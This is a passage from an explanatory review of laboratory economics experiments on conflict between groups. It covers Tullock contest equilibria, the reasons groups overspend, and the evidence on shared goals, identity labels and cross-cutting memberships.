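# What reduces destructive conflict between groups in economic experiments

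## How do experiments measure destruction between groups?

In economic experiments on group conflict, researchers sort people into rival groups in a laboratory, give them money and let them use some of it to beat or damage the other side. The sums are small, often the equivalent of 8 to 22 dollars per participant, but people take home whatever they have left, so money wasted on fighting is a real loss. Because the setting is artificial, researchers can repeat the same conflict dozens of times, which they couldn't do with a strike or a civil war. They can then change one feature, such as whether the rivals may talk, and measure how much less the two sides destroy.

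To measure destruction between groups, experimenters need a benchmark for how much fighting to expect and a game in which fighting costs players money. The group contest provides both.

### The group contest

In a group contest, members of two groups spend money to raise their own group's chance of winning a prize, and the money is lost whoever wins. Heine and Strobel (2020), in *Reward and punishment in a team contest*, give the example of architects' offices competing for a public tender. Each architect puts in her own effort, everyone in the winning office shares the benefit, and the losing office's work is wasted.

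The laboratory version is a lottery, which economists call a Tullock contest after Gordon Tullock, who introduced the model in 1980. Take two groups, A and B, with four members each. Every member starts with an endowment E and decides, alone and at the same time as everyone else, how many lottery tickets to buy for the group at one token apiece. The computer pools the tickets and draws one. If the members of A bought X_A tickets in total and the members of B bought X_B, group A wins with probability

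p = X_A/(X_A + X_B).

If nobody buys a ticket, a fair coin decides. Each member of the winning group then receives v tokens, including members who bought nothing, and the losers receive no prize. A member of A who spends x can therefore expect to earn

E − x + v · X_A/(X_A + X_B).

How much would a purely self-interested member spend? One more ticket costs 1 token. It raises the group's chance of winning by X_B/(X_A + X_B)², the derivative of p, so its expected return to the buyer is v · X_B/(X_A + X_B)². She keeps buying while that return is above 1 and stops when

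v · X_B/(X_A + X_B)² = 1.

A member of B stops spending more when v · X_A/(X_A + X_B)² = 1. The conditions for A and B both hold only if X_A = X_B. If X is this common total, the condition becomes v · X/(2X)² = v/(4X) = 1, so X = v/4. This is the Nash equilibrium prediction, the spending at which no self-interested player would gain by changing only their own choice.

With v = 1,000, each group spends 250 tokens, or 62.5 per member if all four contribute equally. The equilibrium condition fixes only the group's total, so one member contributing all 250 while the other three contribute nothing is also an equilibrium. The formula does not include the number of members, so a group of four should spend the same amount as one person fighting alone.

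Even the equilibrium is wasteful. One group always wins, so the eight players together collect 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 tokens in prizes, and every ticket anyone buys comes out of that sum. Joint earnings are therefore highest when nobody spends anything and a coin toss decides the winner. (Some experimenters pay no prize if both sides spend zero, in which case the best joint outcome is a single ticket.) This peace is fragile because, when neither group is spending, a member who buys one ticket raises her group's chance of winning from 50 percent to certainty, an expected gain to her of 500 tokens for the price of 1.

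Another benchmark, which Heine and Strobel call team reasoning, assumes that the members of each group maximise their group's joint earnings and ignore the other group's. A ticket then counts for four prizes instead of one, and the same derivation gives X = 4v/4 = v, or 1,000 tokens per group.

| With v = 1,000 and two groups of four | Spending per group | Spending per member | Expected gain per member above the endowment |
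|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody spends | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Each member maximises own earnings | 250 | 62.5 | 437.5 |
| Each group maximises its joint earnings | 1,000 | 250 | 250 |

Members who are perfectly loyal to their group, on both sides, end up poorer than members who care only about themselves.

### How much people spend

Participants spend far more than the equilibrium predicts. In *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010) compared contests between groups with contests between individuals. Both groups and individuals spent more than the equilibrium, and groups exceeded it by substantially more, although the equilibrium is the same for both. In an earlier working paper version, Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2008) reported that groups' material losses towards the end of the experiment were 257 percent of the predicted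 level.

Other laboratories have also found that groups spend more than the equilibrium predicts, though the amount varies. Heine and Strobel recruited 372 participants, mostly business and economics students at Maastricht, who kept the same teammates for 15 rounds. When two groups of four competed for a prize of 100 tokens per winning member, the equilibrium was 25 tokens per group, but the reported overspending figures imply that groups spent about 143, nearly six times as much. In Yu and Zheng's *Revenge or collusion?* (2025), a team of four competed against one person for 20 rounds. The equilibrium was again 25 tokens per side, but the teams spent 56.5 on average and the individuals 50.8. Ahn, Isaac and Salmon's *Rent seeking in groups* (2011) found substantial overspending whether individuals faced individuals, groups faced groups, or individuals faced groups.

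Without an intervention, baseline spending ranges from about twice the equilibrium to nearly six times. Part of this range may come from how many tokens groups receive. Heine and Strobel gave each four-member group 400 tokens per round, while Yu and Zheng gave each side 200. But the two designs differ in other ways, and a percentage reduction in one laboratory does not carry over to another with a different baseline. Spending also falls gradually over the rounds without any intervention, as Yu and Zheng found in every version of their game, so a fall from early to late rounds is evidence of an intervention's effect only if it is larger than the fall in a control group.

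Why do people overspend? The explanations matter, because an intervention that works on one cause will do nothing about another.

People may overspend because they enjoy winning for its own sake. Boosey and Brown suggested this explanation, with the enjoyment stronger in some participants than in others, in *Contests with network-based externalities*, a study of individual contestants who gained or lost when a neighbour won. In the formula, a member who values victory itself at w tokens behaves as if the prize were v + w. This can explain mild overspending, but for spending to reach the 143 tokens in Heine and Strobel's baseline, every member would have to value winning at some 470 tokens on top of the prize of 100, which is hard to believe.

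Error is another possible explanation for spending above the equilibrium, and probably a better one than it sounds. In Heine and Strobel's experiment, each group member could spend from 0 to 100 tokens, and the equal-shares equilibrium was 6.25, which left much more room for mistakes above the equilibrium than below it. Somebody who picked at random would spend 50 on average, eight times the equilibrium. Experimenters have tried to isolate the joy of winning by offering a prize worth nothing, on the reasoning that only somebody who likes to win would bid for it. Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta point out in *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* (2014) that people who bid for a worthless prize by mistake are likely to make mistakes with valuable prizes too, so the two kinds of bid would be correlated even if nobody enjoyed winning.

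Participants also spend more if they want to finish ahead of their rivals, because they value a ticket both for raising their own chance of winning the prize and for lowering their rivals' chance.

Researchers call loyalty to a group parochial altruism when it means accepting a personal loss to help one's own side against another. In *Parochial altruism in inter-group conflicts*, Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) measured participants' social orientation with a prisoner's dilemma in one part of the experiment and their behaviour in a conflict in another. They concluded that parochial altruism drove the group conflicts and that they could rule out the competing explanations.

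Heine and Strobel put loyalty and spite into the equilibrium formula. Let a be the weight that a member gives to her teammates' average earnings, and b the weight she gives to the other group's, negative if she wishes them ill. Equilibrium spending becomes

X = (1 + a − b) · v/4.

If a group member values her teammates' earnings at half her own (a = 0.5) and dislikes the rivals' earnings just as strongly (b = −0.5), her group spends twice the selfish amount. But Heine and Strobel assume that both weights lie between −1 and 1, which keeps spending below three times v/4. Yu and Zheng's teams stayed below that limit, but Heine and Strobel's own groups did not, so loyalty and spite of this form cannot fully explain those groups' spending.

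Heine and Strobel also ran the same game without a rival group, replacing the opponents' tickets with 25 blank ones. Groups then spent about 66 tokens on average instead of 143, so a good part of the excess over 25 arises even without a rival. In this version, a lost prize goes to nobody and the group as a whole gains from spending up to 75 tokens, so spending 66 looks much like ordinary teamwork. The rival's presence roughly doubled spending, but hostility can't be assumed to explain the whole increase, because the version without a rival also removed the uncertainty about what the other side would do and the word "team" from the instructions.

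Yu and Zheng suggest that a member may also expect her teammates to follow her example, so that each extra token she spends leads them to spend more. She then buys tickets as if they were cheaper than they are, even if she feels no affection for the group. Her expectation is reasonable in a game where teams stay the same for 20 rounds.

### Games that separate the motives

Contest spending reflects all these motives, so it is hard to tell which of them an intervention has changed. Researchers use simpler games to separate the motives.

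In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma (IPD), contributing costs the member, helps the member's group and harms the other group. Suppose two groups of three play, and each player has a token worth 2. A player who contributes her token gives 1 to every member of her own group, including herself, and takes 1 from every member of the other group. She ends up 1 worse off, her group gains 1 in total, and the other group loses 3. If all six contribute, each gives up 2, receives 3 from their own group and loses 3 to the other, so everyone ends up 2 worse off than if all had kept their tokens.

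As in the contest, selfishness, loyalty to the group and concern for the common good lead to different choices in the intergroup prisoner's dilemma (IPD). But in the IPD a selfish player contributes nothing, whatever the others do. Contributions are much better evidence of concern for the group than contest tickets are, because players can't contribute by misjudging a lottery or overshooting a positive equilibrium. They still don't show whether a player wanted to help her own group or hurt the other, since each token does both. A variant that also lets players help their group without harming the other can distinguish these motives.

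In a money-burning game, a player pays to destroy some of another player's earnings, and nobody receives the destroyed money. Because neither the player nor her group gains anything, the game measures willingness to harm for its own sake or out of envy, rather than to win or to help her group. Comparing how much people burn of their own group's money and of the other group's shows how much the group divide affects whom they harm.

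Outgroup punishment means paying to reduce the earnings of a member of the other group. The action is the same as burning a rival's money, but it usually comes after the target has done something, so researchers can use it to measure retaliation, which they cannot do with a one-off burning decision. They can check whether people punish more when a rival has attacked than when the rival has held back, and whether they punish an outsider more harshly than a teammate for the same act. Researchers need several rounds to see whether the target hits back.

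These games measure different things. In *The psychology of intergroup conflict*, Böhm, Rusch and Baron (2020) reviewed the theories and measures that psychologists use and treated prejudice, discrimination and engagement in conflict as separate outcomes. A participant can favour her own group when dividing money and still decline to pay for an attack, so a drop in favouritism is weak evidence that contest spending would also drop.

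### Cooperation inside the group feeds the fight

Most of what economists know about getting people to cooperate comes from experiments with a single group. In the standard public goods game, members contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone, but each is tempted to free ride on the others. Contributions tend to rise when members can pay to punish free riders, and higher contributions in this game leave the group richer.

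When the same group enters a contest, the free rider does the most for the two groups' combined earnings, because the tokens she keeps are not destroyed. Anything that persuades her to contribute, such as pressure, gratitude or team spirit, moves the group from the second row of the table above towards the third.

Abbink and colleagues let members see what each teammate had put into the contest and then pay to punish one another. This does not change the equilibrium, since a selfish player never pays to punish. Yet they report losses of 869 percent of the equilibrium level, compared with 257 percent without punishment. The differences between members also shrank, as low spenders raised their spending toward that of their teammates. With a prize of 1,000 tokens, losses at that rate come to 543 tokens per member, more than the 500 that an average member can expect to win, so the players would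 have been better off without the contest.

Heine and Strobel did not reproduce this with punishment alone. Their groups spent about 122 tokens per round when members could punish each other and 143 when they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. A likely reason is that taking one token from a teammate cost one token in their game, whereas Abbink and colleagues made punishment cheaper relative to the damage it did. Members who were punished did not significantly change their contest spending in the next round, but those who were rewarded spent significantly more, by about a fifth of a token for each token of reward.

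When Heine and Strobel made both tools available at once, spending rose to roughly 219 tokens per group, almost nine times the equilibrium, and participants earned about 22 percent less than in the other treatments. So the escalation does not depend specifically on punishment, since small gifts of tokens between teammates helped produce spending on the same scale.

To reduce conflict, an intervention must therefore weaken or redirect members' willingness to sacrifice for their group against the other. Many familiar ways of building trust and solidarity strengthen that willingness when they operate within each group separately.

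### Three tests for a result

Some experiments study conflict between individuals, and others study conflict between groups. Yu and Zheng note that researchers have found several effective remedies for conflict between individuals, including communication, side payments and devices that help rivals coordinate, but have rarely tried such remedies on groups. These remedies may not work as well there, because groups start from a higher level of spending, their members can reward and punish one another, and an understanding between two groups of four can be broken by any of the eight people buying a ticket.

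Experiments need to measure harm separately from cooperation, because in a contest, contributing more to one's own group increases destruction. An experimenter who measured only how well teammates worked together would count Heine and Strobel's most wasteful treatment as their greatest success. A treatment also has to reduce the total harm across both sides. Yu and Zheng tried a rule that took 20 tokens from whichever member of the team had spent the most. Team members cut their spending, but the lone rival, who was not subject to the rule, spent about 8 to 12 tokens more a round in their estimates, and the total did not fall. When they applied the deduction only if the team had spent at least as much as its rival, total spending was 58 percent of the baseline. With only eight contests in each treatment, however, that reduction was only marginally significant in their regressions.

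Some interventions change payoffs, while others change only perceptions. A fine or a payment changes what a selfish player should do. Giving two groups a common name, or letting them exchange non-binding messages, doesn't change the payoff formula. If spending on conflict then falls, it is because players care about different people or expect different things of them, and the effect may vanish among players who do neither.

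Yu and Zheng call their deductions "revenge", but the experimenters' rule imposed them rather than a rival, so they are a change in payoffs, not outgroup punishment. Yu and Zheng also argue that the deductions leave the equilibrium at 25 tokens per side, because a fixed loss of 20 drops out of the derivative. That argument holds for tiny changes in spending but overlooks a jump in the expected loss. If four teammates spend 6.25 tokens each, they tie for the top place and each has a one-in-four chance of losing 20 tokens, an expected loss of 5. A member who spends one token less avoids that loss, while her lower chance of the prize reduces her expected winnings by about the token she saves. Even a purely selfish player would therefore cut back, so the fall in the team's spending under this rule is not evidence that anyone came to feel differently about the other side.

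## Does a shared identity make rival groups fight less?

Peacemakers often try to change how rivals feel about each other by giving them a shared goal or a shared label. A shared goal changes what people earn, because each side loses more by fighting when it needs the other to get something it wants. A shared label, such as a common name or nationality, changes only how people see each other. The best-known study of reconciliation between groups tested shared goals, so its success is not evidence that a shared label would have worked.

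### The boys' camp

*Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* (Sherif, 1958) summarised experiments at boys' summer camps in the United States. In the 1954 camp, Sherif's team tried to undo a conflict it had created. The boys were about eleven or twelve, healthy and successful at school, and came from settled Protestant families of similar class. They had not known each other before the camp and did not know they were being studied.

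The staff first formed two groups by giving each one tasks that needed everybody's help. They then held a tournament with prizes only for the winning group. The boys began to insult the other group, fight with it and raid its cabins, and eventually they wanted nothing more to do with it. At the same time, solidarity within each group grew.

Sherif's team first tried simple contact through pleasant activities. The groups ate in the same dining room, watched a film in the same hall and sat near each other at other entertainments. None of this helped. The boys used the meetings to call each other names, and some of the abuse turned physical.

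The team then set problems that neither group could solve alone, which Sherif called superordinate goals. The camp ran short of water, the boys wanted a film that neither group could get without pooling resources, and when everyone was hungry, the only vehicle that could fetch food needed repair. The groups cooperated each time, and their hostility faded over the series of tasks. During the conflict, the boys in one group had named almost nobody from the other group as a friend, but afterwards 23 percent of the friends they named were from that group. In the other group, the share rose to 36 percent. The harshest judgements, such as that all of the other group were "stinkers", fell from 21 to 1.5 percent of ratings in one group and from 36.5 to 6 percent in the other.

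These are large changes, but the design doesn't rule out other explanations. The joint tasks came after the contact phase, so more time had also passed since the tournament. Sherif describes no comparison camp where the staff left the hostility to fade by itself. His significance tests count individual friendship choices and ratings, although boys in the same camp influence one another and the camp had only one pair of groups. An experimental economist would treat the whole camp as a single observation. The boys were also unusually alike, and their quarrel had begun at the camp.

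The boys came to like their rivals after the joint tasks, but not because the two groups had dissolved. Most of the boys' friends were still from their own group, and their opinion of that group did not change significantly.

A shared goal can also reduce fighting between people who feel nothing for each other, as the contest model shows. Suppose that members can put unspent tokens into a joint project, which repays each contributor 2 tokens for every token she puts in, as long as both groups take part. A ticket then costs her 2 tokens in lost earnings instead of 1. She stops buying when

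v · X_B/(X_A + X_B)² = 2,

and each group's equilibrium spending falls from v/4 to v/8. With a prize of 1,000 tokens per winning member, that is 125 tokens instead of 250. Nobody has to change her mind about the other side, but somebody does have to supply a project that pays.

A shared enemy also gives groups a shared goal. Sherif used a shared enemy in his 1949 camp, and it pulled the groups together. He left it out in 1954 because uniting some groups against others leads to larger and more destructive conflicts in the long run.

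### Identity as a weight on other people's earnings

Economists usually model a label as a change in how much a person cares about what others earn. In a contest, a win also brings a member's teammates the prize and costs the rivals theirs. If she gives weight a to her teammates' earnings and b to the rivals', victory is worth (1 + a − b) · v to her instead of v, which is the reasoning behind Heine and Strobel's formula for equilibrium spending:

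X = (1 + a − b) · v/4.

More weight on one's own group raises spending, and more weight on the rivals lowers it. With v = 1,000, the formula gives these amounts:

| How members feel | a | b | Spending per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to everyone else | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Loyal to teammates, indifferent to rivals | 0.5 | 0 | 375 |
| Loyal to teammates, hostile to rivals | 0.5 | −0.5 | 500 |
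| Equally fond of teammates and rivals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 250 |

If a shared identity made people equally fond of both sides, it would cancel the effect of loyalty, but it would only lower spending to what selfish players spend. If it raised affection for teammates more than for rivals, spending would go up.

This result depends partly on the assumption that members care about group averages. If a member instead gives each of the seven other players' payoffs the same weight θ, victory is worth (1 + 3θ − 4θ) · v to her, because she has three teammates and four rivals. Each group then spends (1 − θ) · v/4. Mild concern for everyone (θ = 0.1) would reduce each group's spending from 250 tokens to 225, and spending would fall to zero only if each member weighted everyone else's payoff as heavily as her own (θ = 1).

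Groups in the laboratory spend two to six times as much on conflict as they would in the selfish equilibrium, so even reducing spending to the equilibrium level would be a large gain. A shared label can achieve that only if loyalty and spite caused the excess and the label is strong enough to change how much weight people give to their own group's and their rivals' payoffs.

In *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, Chen and Li measured how much a group label assigned in the laboratory changes social preferences. They recruited 566 participants, mostly students at the University of Michigan. In the main version, participants chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky, and the experimenters sorted them into two groups by taste. Members of each group chatted online about who had painted two further pictures, and then everyone divided tokens between other participants. Finally,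 participants played a series of two-person games. In each game, they stated what they would do if the other person came from their own group and if the other person came from the other group.

Chen and Li assumed that players give a weight w to the other person's earnings and 1 − w to their own, and estimated w from the players' choices. Control participants played the games without being assigned to groups.

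| The other person is | w when the player is ahead | w when the player is behind |
|---|---|---|
| From the player's own group | 0.474 | −0.008 |
| In the control, without groups | 0.427 | −0.049 |
| From the other group | 0.323 | −0.112 |

A negative weight means the player would give up a little money to see the other person earn less. Players who were behind put a negative weight on outsiders' earnings, but their estimated weight on the earnings of their own group's members was indistinguishable from zero. They were also about 13 percentage points less likely to punish a member of their own group than an outsider for treating them badly.

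When a player was ahead, sorting people into groups added about 0.05 to the weight on insiders and took about 0.10 off the weight on outsiders, compared with the control. On these estimates, the division harmed relations between groups more than it helped relations within them, which is a reason to hope that a common label could undo some of the damage. But these were two-person games with no prize to fight over, and the chat and the token-sharing had reinforced the label. According to Chen and Li's review of earlier work, Eckel and Grossman found that merely identifying people with a team was not enough to overcome self-interest, but that solving problems as a team raised cooperation.

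A label may also work by changing what people expect of each other, without changing how much they care about each other. Chen and Li describe a study by Yamagishi and Kiyonari in which players of a prisoner's dilemma cooperated more with their own group when both players chose at the same time. The difference disappeared when players moved first and believed the other person would respond to their choice. Yamagishi and Kiyonari concluded that people favour their own group because they expect its members to return favours.

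If that is right, a common label faces an extra difficulty in a contest. It has to make each side expect the other to hold back, but a side that expects this can win with little effort. Trust that would sustain cooperation in other games therefore gives each side a reason to exploit the other's restraint, unless people also care about the rival or expect to meet it again.

### What labels do in contests

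In *Social Identity and Group Contests*, Zaunbrecher and Riedl (2016) tested whether a stronger attachment to one's own group raises spending on the contest. The identity they induced made members feel closer to their group but did not make them spend more.

Laboratory labels may be too trivial to matter. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished classifications, such as shoe size, from identities that give people a strong sense of belonging, and argued that only such identities inflame conflict. In *Identity and Group Conflict*, Chowdhury, Jeon and Ramalingam (2016) tested this argument with 216 students at the University of East Anglia. Each contest set three East Asian students against three white students for 20 rounds. Every student received 60 tokens a round, and each member of the winning group won 40 more. In equilibrium, each group would spend a total of 10 tokens a round on the contest.

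The groups had the same racial make-up in all three versions of the experiment, and only the instructions differed. In the baseline, the experimenters said nothing about who was in which group. In the second version, they called one group green and the other blue. In the third, they told participants that everyone in their own group shared their race and everyone in the other group was of the other race.

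| Information given to participants | Average spending per group (equilibrium 10) |
|---|---|
| No label | 34.9 |
| Colour label | 38.0 |
| Race | 46.0 |

Revealing race raised spending by 32 percent. Each group spent 46 tokens, so together they spent 92 tokens competing for prizes worth 120. About two-fifths of the increase came from people who would otherwise have spent nothing, and the rest came from higher spending among those who did take part. Women in both racial groups accounted for the rise.

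The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Each version of the experiment had only 12 independent pairs of groups, and a test that compares whole pairs gives a p-value of 0.083 for race against the baseline, which is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. A regression on individual choices does find a significant difference at that level. For the colour label, the pair test gives a p-value of 0.326. With so few pairs, the test could easily miss a modest effect, and spending with colours was 9 percent above the baseline. Chowdhury, Jeon and Ramalingam nevertheless read the result as support for Sen's view that a classification has no effect.

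The instructions about race told participants both that their teammates were like them and that their rivals were not. The extra spending could therefore come from more loyalty to teammates (a higher a) or more hostility to rivals (a lower b). Chowdhury, Jeon and Ramalingam acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two.

In the experiment, groups that did not know about the racial divide spent 24 percent less than groups that did. An organiser who controls what rivals know about each other might therefore prevent some fighting by not revealing a divisive identity. This doesn't help when people can already see who belongs to which group, and it differs from giving them a shared identity.

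It is less certain than the formula implies that weights on other people's earnings drive contest spending at all. Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Sheremeta, in *In-Group Versus Out-Group Preferences in Intergroup Conflict*, tried to remove those weights by replacing other participants with recorded choices. They ran a contest between groups of three with 180 participants, an endowment of 60 tokens, a prize of 60 for each winner and an equilibrium of 15 tokens per group. In the standard version, everyone was a live participant. In the second, a live group played against a computer that reproduced the choices of a group from an earlier session, so nobody on the other side could gain or lose. In the third, the teammates were recordings too, so the participant's choices affected only her own earnings. Each version was run in two forms, one in which participants knew that their group shared a preference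 for Klee or Kandinsky and that their rivals preferred the other painter, and one in which they did not.

Over 20 rounds, average spending per person stayed between 14.4 and 15.6 tokens in all six conditions, about three times the equilibrium for a group of three. Spending did not differ significantly depending on whether teammates and rivals were live or recorded, or whether participants knew about the painters. When Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Sheremeta compared matching groups, participants spent 0.07 tokens more per person with everybody present than with only recordings, with a standard error of 0.68. The true difference could be up to about 10 percent, which is too small to explain spending three times the equilibrium.

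If people overspend just as much when nobody is there to help or hurt, then enjoyment of winning or plain error must cause most of the overspending, and no label can remove those. One sign that other people mattered was that participants who played only with recordings spent 5 tokens or less in 33 percent of their choices, compared with 22 percent when everybody was present. But average spending was the same, so the remaining choices made against recordings must have been higher.

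This evidence conflicts with Abbink and colleagues' conclusion that parochial altruism drives group conflict, but neither result is conclusive. The recordings came from real people, and participants may still have treated them as teammates and opponents. Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Sheremeta suggest that the replacement may not switch off social preferences, because an earlier experiment with individual contestants used the same method and also found no difference. Taste in paintings is also a poor substitute for the identities people really fight over.

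Results with real identities are mixed. *Identity, Communication, and Conflict* (Bhaumik, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with Hindus and Muslims in India that had much the same result as the one on race. But Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Sheremeta cite work by Huang and colleagues in which political partisanship had no effect on competitive behaviour.

Bhaumik and colleagues' own experiment comes closest to testing the effect of a label that rivals share, though its players competed as individuals, not groups. At the University of Nottingham, 316 British and immigrant students played 20 rounds against a new opponent each time. Each had 200 pence to bid for a prize of 200 pence, and the equilibrium bid was 50. In half of the versions, players learned their opponent's age, season of birth, and whether they were British or an immigrant. The experimenters included age and season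 of birth so that immigration status would not stand out as the purpose of the study. Because the computer drew opponents at random, some players knew they were facing a rival who shared their status.

When players knew whether their opponent was British or an immigrant and could not send messages, they bid about the same against either. British players bid 70.7 pence on average against another British player and 71.0 against an immigrant, while immigrants bid 81.7 against another immigrant and 82.9 against a British player. In a regression with controls, pairs who knew they shared a status bid almost exactly the same as players who had no information about their opponent's status.

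The experimenters also let some players send a ready-made description of themselves before bidding, such as that they valued family or treated everyone equally. The messages could not contain plans or promises. Average bids did not fall, and the message a player received had no detectable effect on her bid. But players who sent the message about family or friendship bid about 5 pence more in those rounds than their other choices would predict.

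This result is discouraging for shared labels, but narrow. "Immigrant" covers people from many countries who may feel little in common, and being British is not very distinctive at a British university. The opponents also met only once and competed as individuals. A label that people cared about, or had earned together, might work better.

### Giving more is not the same as harming less

A common identity looks more promising in nested public goods games, where each player divides her tokens between a private account, a fund that benefits her own small group and a fund that benefits everyone. Wit and Kerr (2002), in *"Me Versus Just Us Versus Us All" Categorization and Cooperation in Nested Social Dilemmas*, found that players gave more to the widest fund when the situation emphasised the membership that all players shared. Buchan and colleagues (2011), in *Global Social Identity and Global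 Cooperation*, ran such a game with members of the public in six countries. People who said they identified with the world as a whole gave more to the global fund, even after the researchers controlled for what those people expected others to give. Because the researchers measured identification instead of creating it, some other trait may explain both the identification and the giving.

Neither result implies that a common identity would reduce fighting, because players in these games cannot harm the other group. A player who puts everything into her own group's fund gives outsiders nothing, but they keep all the money they started with, whereas in a contest the same loyalty would make them lose the prize.

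An identity that persuaded selfish people to give would improve the result of a nested public goods game. In a contest, however, free riders limit the destruction, so the same identity could make the result worse if the new generosity went mainly to teammates.

Giving and harming may also depend on different feelings. Chen and Li estimated that players put a positive weight on an outsider's earnings when they were ahead and a negative weight, or envy, when they were behind. The same person could share with a poorer outsider and pay to hurt a richer one. Contests put one side behind in every round, so peace depends on how people treat a rival who has just beaten them. The most encouraging evidence for shared membership here is Chen and Li's finding that being in the same group removed nearly all of the envy and some of the punishment. But they only compared insiders with outsiders, and did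 not test the effect of turning outsiders who were already in conflict into insiders.

No published experiment seems to have given two rival groups a superordinate identity, a membership that includes both of them, and then measured how much they spent on a contest or how much of each other's money they burned, although a less visible one may exist. To separate the effect of a shared label from that of a shared goal, such an experiment would need three versions with the same number of rounds: one with only a common name, one with only a joint project that pays both sides, and one with neither. It would also need many more groups than usual. With 12 pairs in each version, Chowdhury, Jeon and Ramalingam could barely detect a rise of 32 percent when they revealed race, and a new name is likely to have a smaller effect.

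## Do overlapping memberships weaken hostility?

Rivals can also have something in common without a label that covers everybody. Suppose a city has northerners and southerners, and people from both communities work either at the port or on the railway. A northerner who works at the port then faces four kinds of people:

| | Works at the port | Works on the railway |
|---|---|---|
| Northerner | shares both memberships | shares her region only |
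| Southerner | shares her job only | shares neither |

To a northern port worker, a southern port worker is a rival by region but a colleague by job. The job is a cross-cutting membership, a second membership shared by some people on both sides of the main divide. If people hesitate to hurt colleagues, it could restrain a conflict without anyone having to stop being a northerner or a southerner. But if all the northerners worked at the port and all the southerners on the railway, the jobs would deepen the divide.

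### Three ways to combine two memberships

Willcox, Imada and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of race and political identity on interpersonal cooperation*, describe several ways in which people might respond to someone who shares one membership but not the other. In the additive pattern, each shared membership improves how people treat someone, so they treat the southern port worker better than someone who shares neither membership but worse than someone who shares both. Under dominance, people respond to one membership and ignore the other. Under exclusion, people treat anyone who doesn't share both memberships as an outsider.

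The contest model shows what each pattern would mean for fighting. Take two groups of four, north and south, each with two port workers and two railway workers. A northern port worker has one teammate who shares both memberships and two who share only her region. Among her rivals, two share only her job and two share neither membership. If g is the weight she gives to the earnings of each kind of person, each group's equilibrium spending is

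X = (1 + g_both + 2·g_region − 2·g_job − 2·g_neither) · v/4.

Suppose the prize v is 1,000 tokens per winning member and anyone who fully counts as a fellow member gets a weight of 0.2.

| Pattern | Shares both | Region only | Job only | Neither | Spending per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 300 |
| Dominance of region | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Exclusion | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

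If jobs followed the regional divide, teammates would share both memberships and rivals would share neither, so each group would spend 400 tokens under all three patterns. Mixing the jobs cuts that spending by a quarter, unless region dominates. Exclusion reduces spending as much as the additive pattern does. It doesn't make northerners care more about their rivals, but it makes them care less about northerners with the other job. Spending falls most when the job dominates, to 200 tokens, which is less than selfish players would spend.

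### How much people give to someone who shares one membership

Imada, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and crossed categorization in a minimal group context*, created two group memberships that meant nothing outside the laboratory. American students rated paintings and estimated the number of dots in briefly shown pictures. Regardless of their answers, the experimenters told every student that their taste in art put them in Group A and their way of estimating dots put them in Group Y.

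The students then imagined playing a prisoner's dilemma with four different partners. Each player had 300 cents, and every cent a player sent to the partner doubled in value on the way. After each choice, the students also guessed how much the partner had sent. The 367 students in the final analysis gave these average answers:

| Partner | Cents sent | Cents expected from the partner |
|---|---|---|
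| Shares both groups | 209 | 201 |
| Shares only the dot group | 181 | 165 |
| Shares only the art group | 170 | 153 |
| Shares neither | 168 | 145 |

Sharing both groups was worth more than the sum of sharing each one, although Imada and colleagues describe the two effects as additive. Sharing only the dot group was worth 13 cents to a partner, and sharing only the art group was worth 2, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the effects simply added up, a partner who shared both groups would have received about 184 cents. Such partners received 209, and the difference is statistically significant. About four-fifths of the gap between a full insider and a full outsider appeared only with the second shared membership, a pattern closer to exclusion than to addition.

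These averages also give a rough idea of how mixing would affect a divide between the art groups. If the dot groups were split along the same line, students would send 209 cents to their own side and 168 to the other, a gap of 41. If the dot groups were evenly mixed across the line, students would send about 190 and 175, a gap of 15. The bias would fall by more than half, but mostly because students would give their own side 20 cents less, while giving the other side only 7 cents more. Where only giving matters, that does more harm than good. It might still help in a contest, because generosity towards teammates makes the conflict worse.

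Imada and colleagues also tested two explanations for why people favour those who share a membership with them. According to bounded generalized reciprocity, people assume that favours are returned within their group, so they expect cooperation from fellow members and care about their own reputation among them. One shared membership should be enough to produce this favouritism, and a second should add nothing. According to the social identity approach, people favour groups they see as part of themselves, so two shared memberships should produce more favouritism than one.

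The amounts sent contradict the prediction that one shared membership is enough. But students who identified more strongly with a group did not favour its members more, although a simple version of the social identity account predicts that they would. Students also identified more with the art group, although the dot group had the larger effect on what they sent. They were slightly more concerned about their reputation when their partner shared a group with them, but this did not explain their giving.

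Students' expectations of their partners better explained the effect of shared membership. Students sent about 0.42 cents more for each additional cent they expected from a partner, and this link accounted for part of the effect. However, the experimenters did not vary expectations, and students stated them only after deciding what to send, so some may have expected generosity because they had just been generous.

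In *Shared group memberships mitigate intergroup bias in cooperation*, Uğurlar and colleagues (2023) report three preregistered experiments with real payments and 292, 501 and 292 participants. In all three, people cooperated more with partners who shared more of their group memberships. The memberships were arbitrary preferences for a shape and a colour in one experiment, political orientation and ethnicity in another, and political orientation and religion in the last.

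This result may be weaker support for the additive pattern than it appears. Willcox and colleagues point out that the analysis of politics and race averaged the two kinds of partner who shared one membership, and such an average can hide dominance. Suppose people ignore race and send 40 cents to anyone who shares their politics and 20 cents to anyone who doesn't. Partners who share only politics then receive 40 cents, and those who share only race receive 20. The average is 30 cents, halfway between full insiders and full outsiders, as the additive pattern would predict.

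Willcox and colleagues therefore reanalysed the data on politics and race, collected from 459 Black and white Americans in September 2020, and ran a similar experiment with 445 others in 2022. In 2020, participants could send up to 50 cents to each partner. In 2022, the partners were fictitious, and participants could send up to 10 points, which they believed would improve the receiver's chances in a lottery. The table shows how much more participants sent to a partner who shared their politics or race, as a percentage of the maximum they could send.

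| Participants | Shared politics, 2020 | Shared race, 2020 | Shared politics, 2022 | Shared race, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White liberals | +23 | −4 | +9 | −4 |
| White conservatives | +9 | +4 | +17 | not significant |
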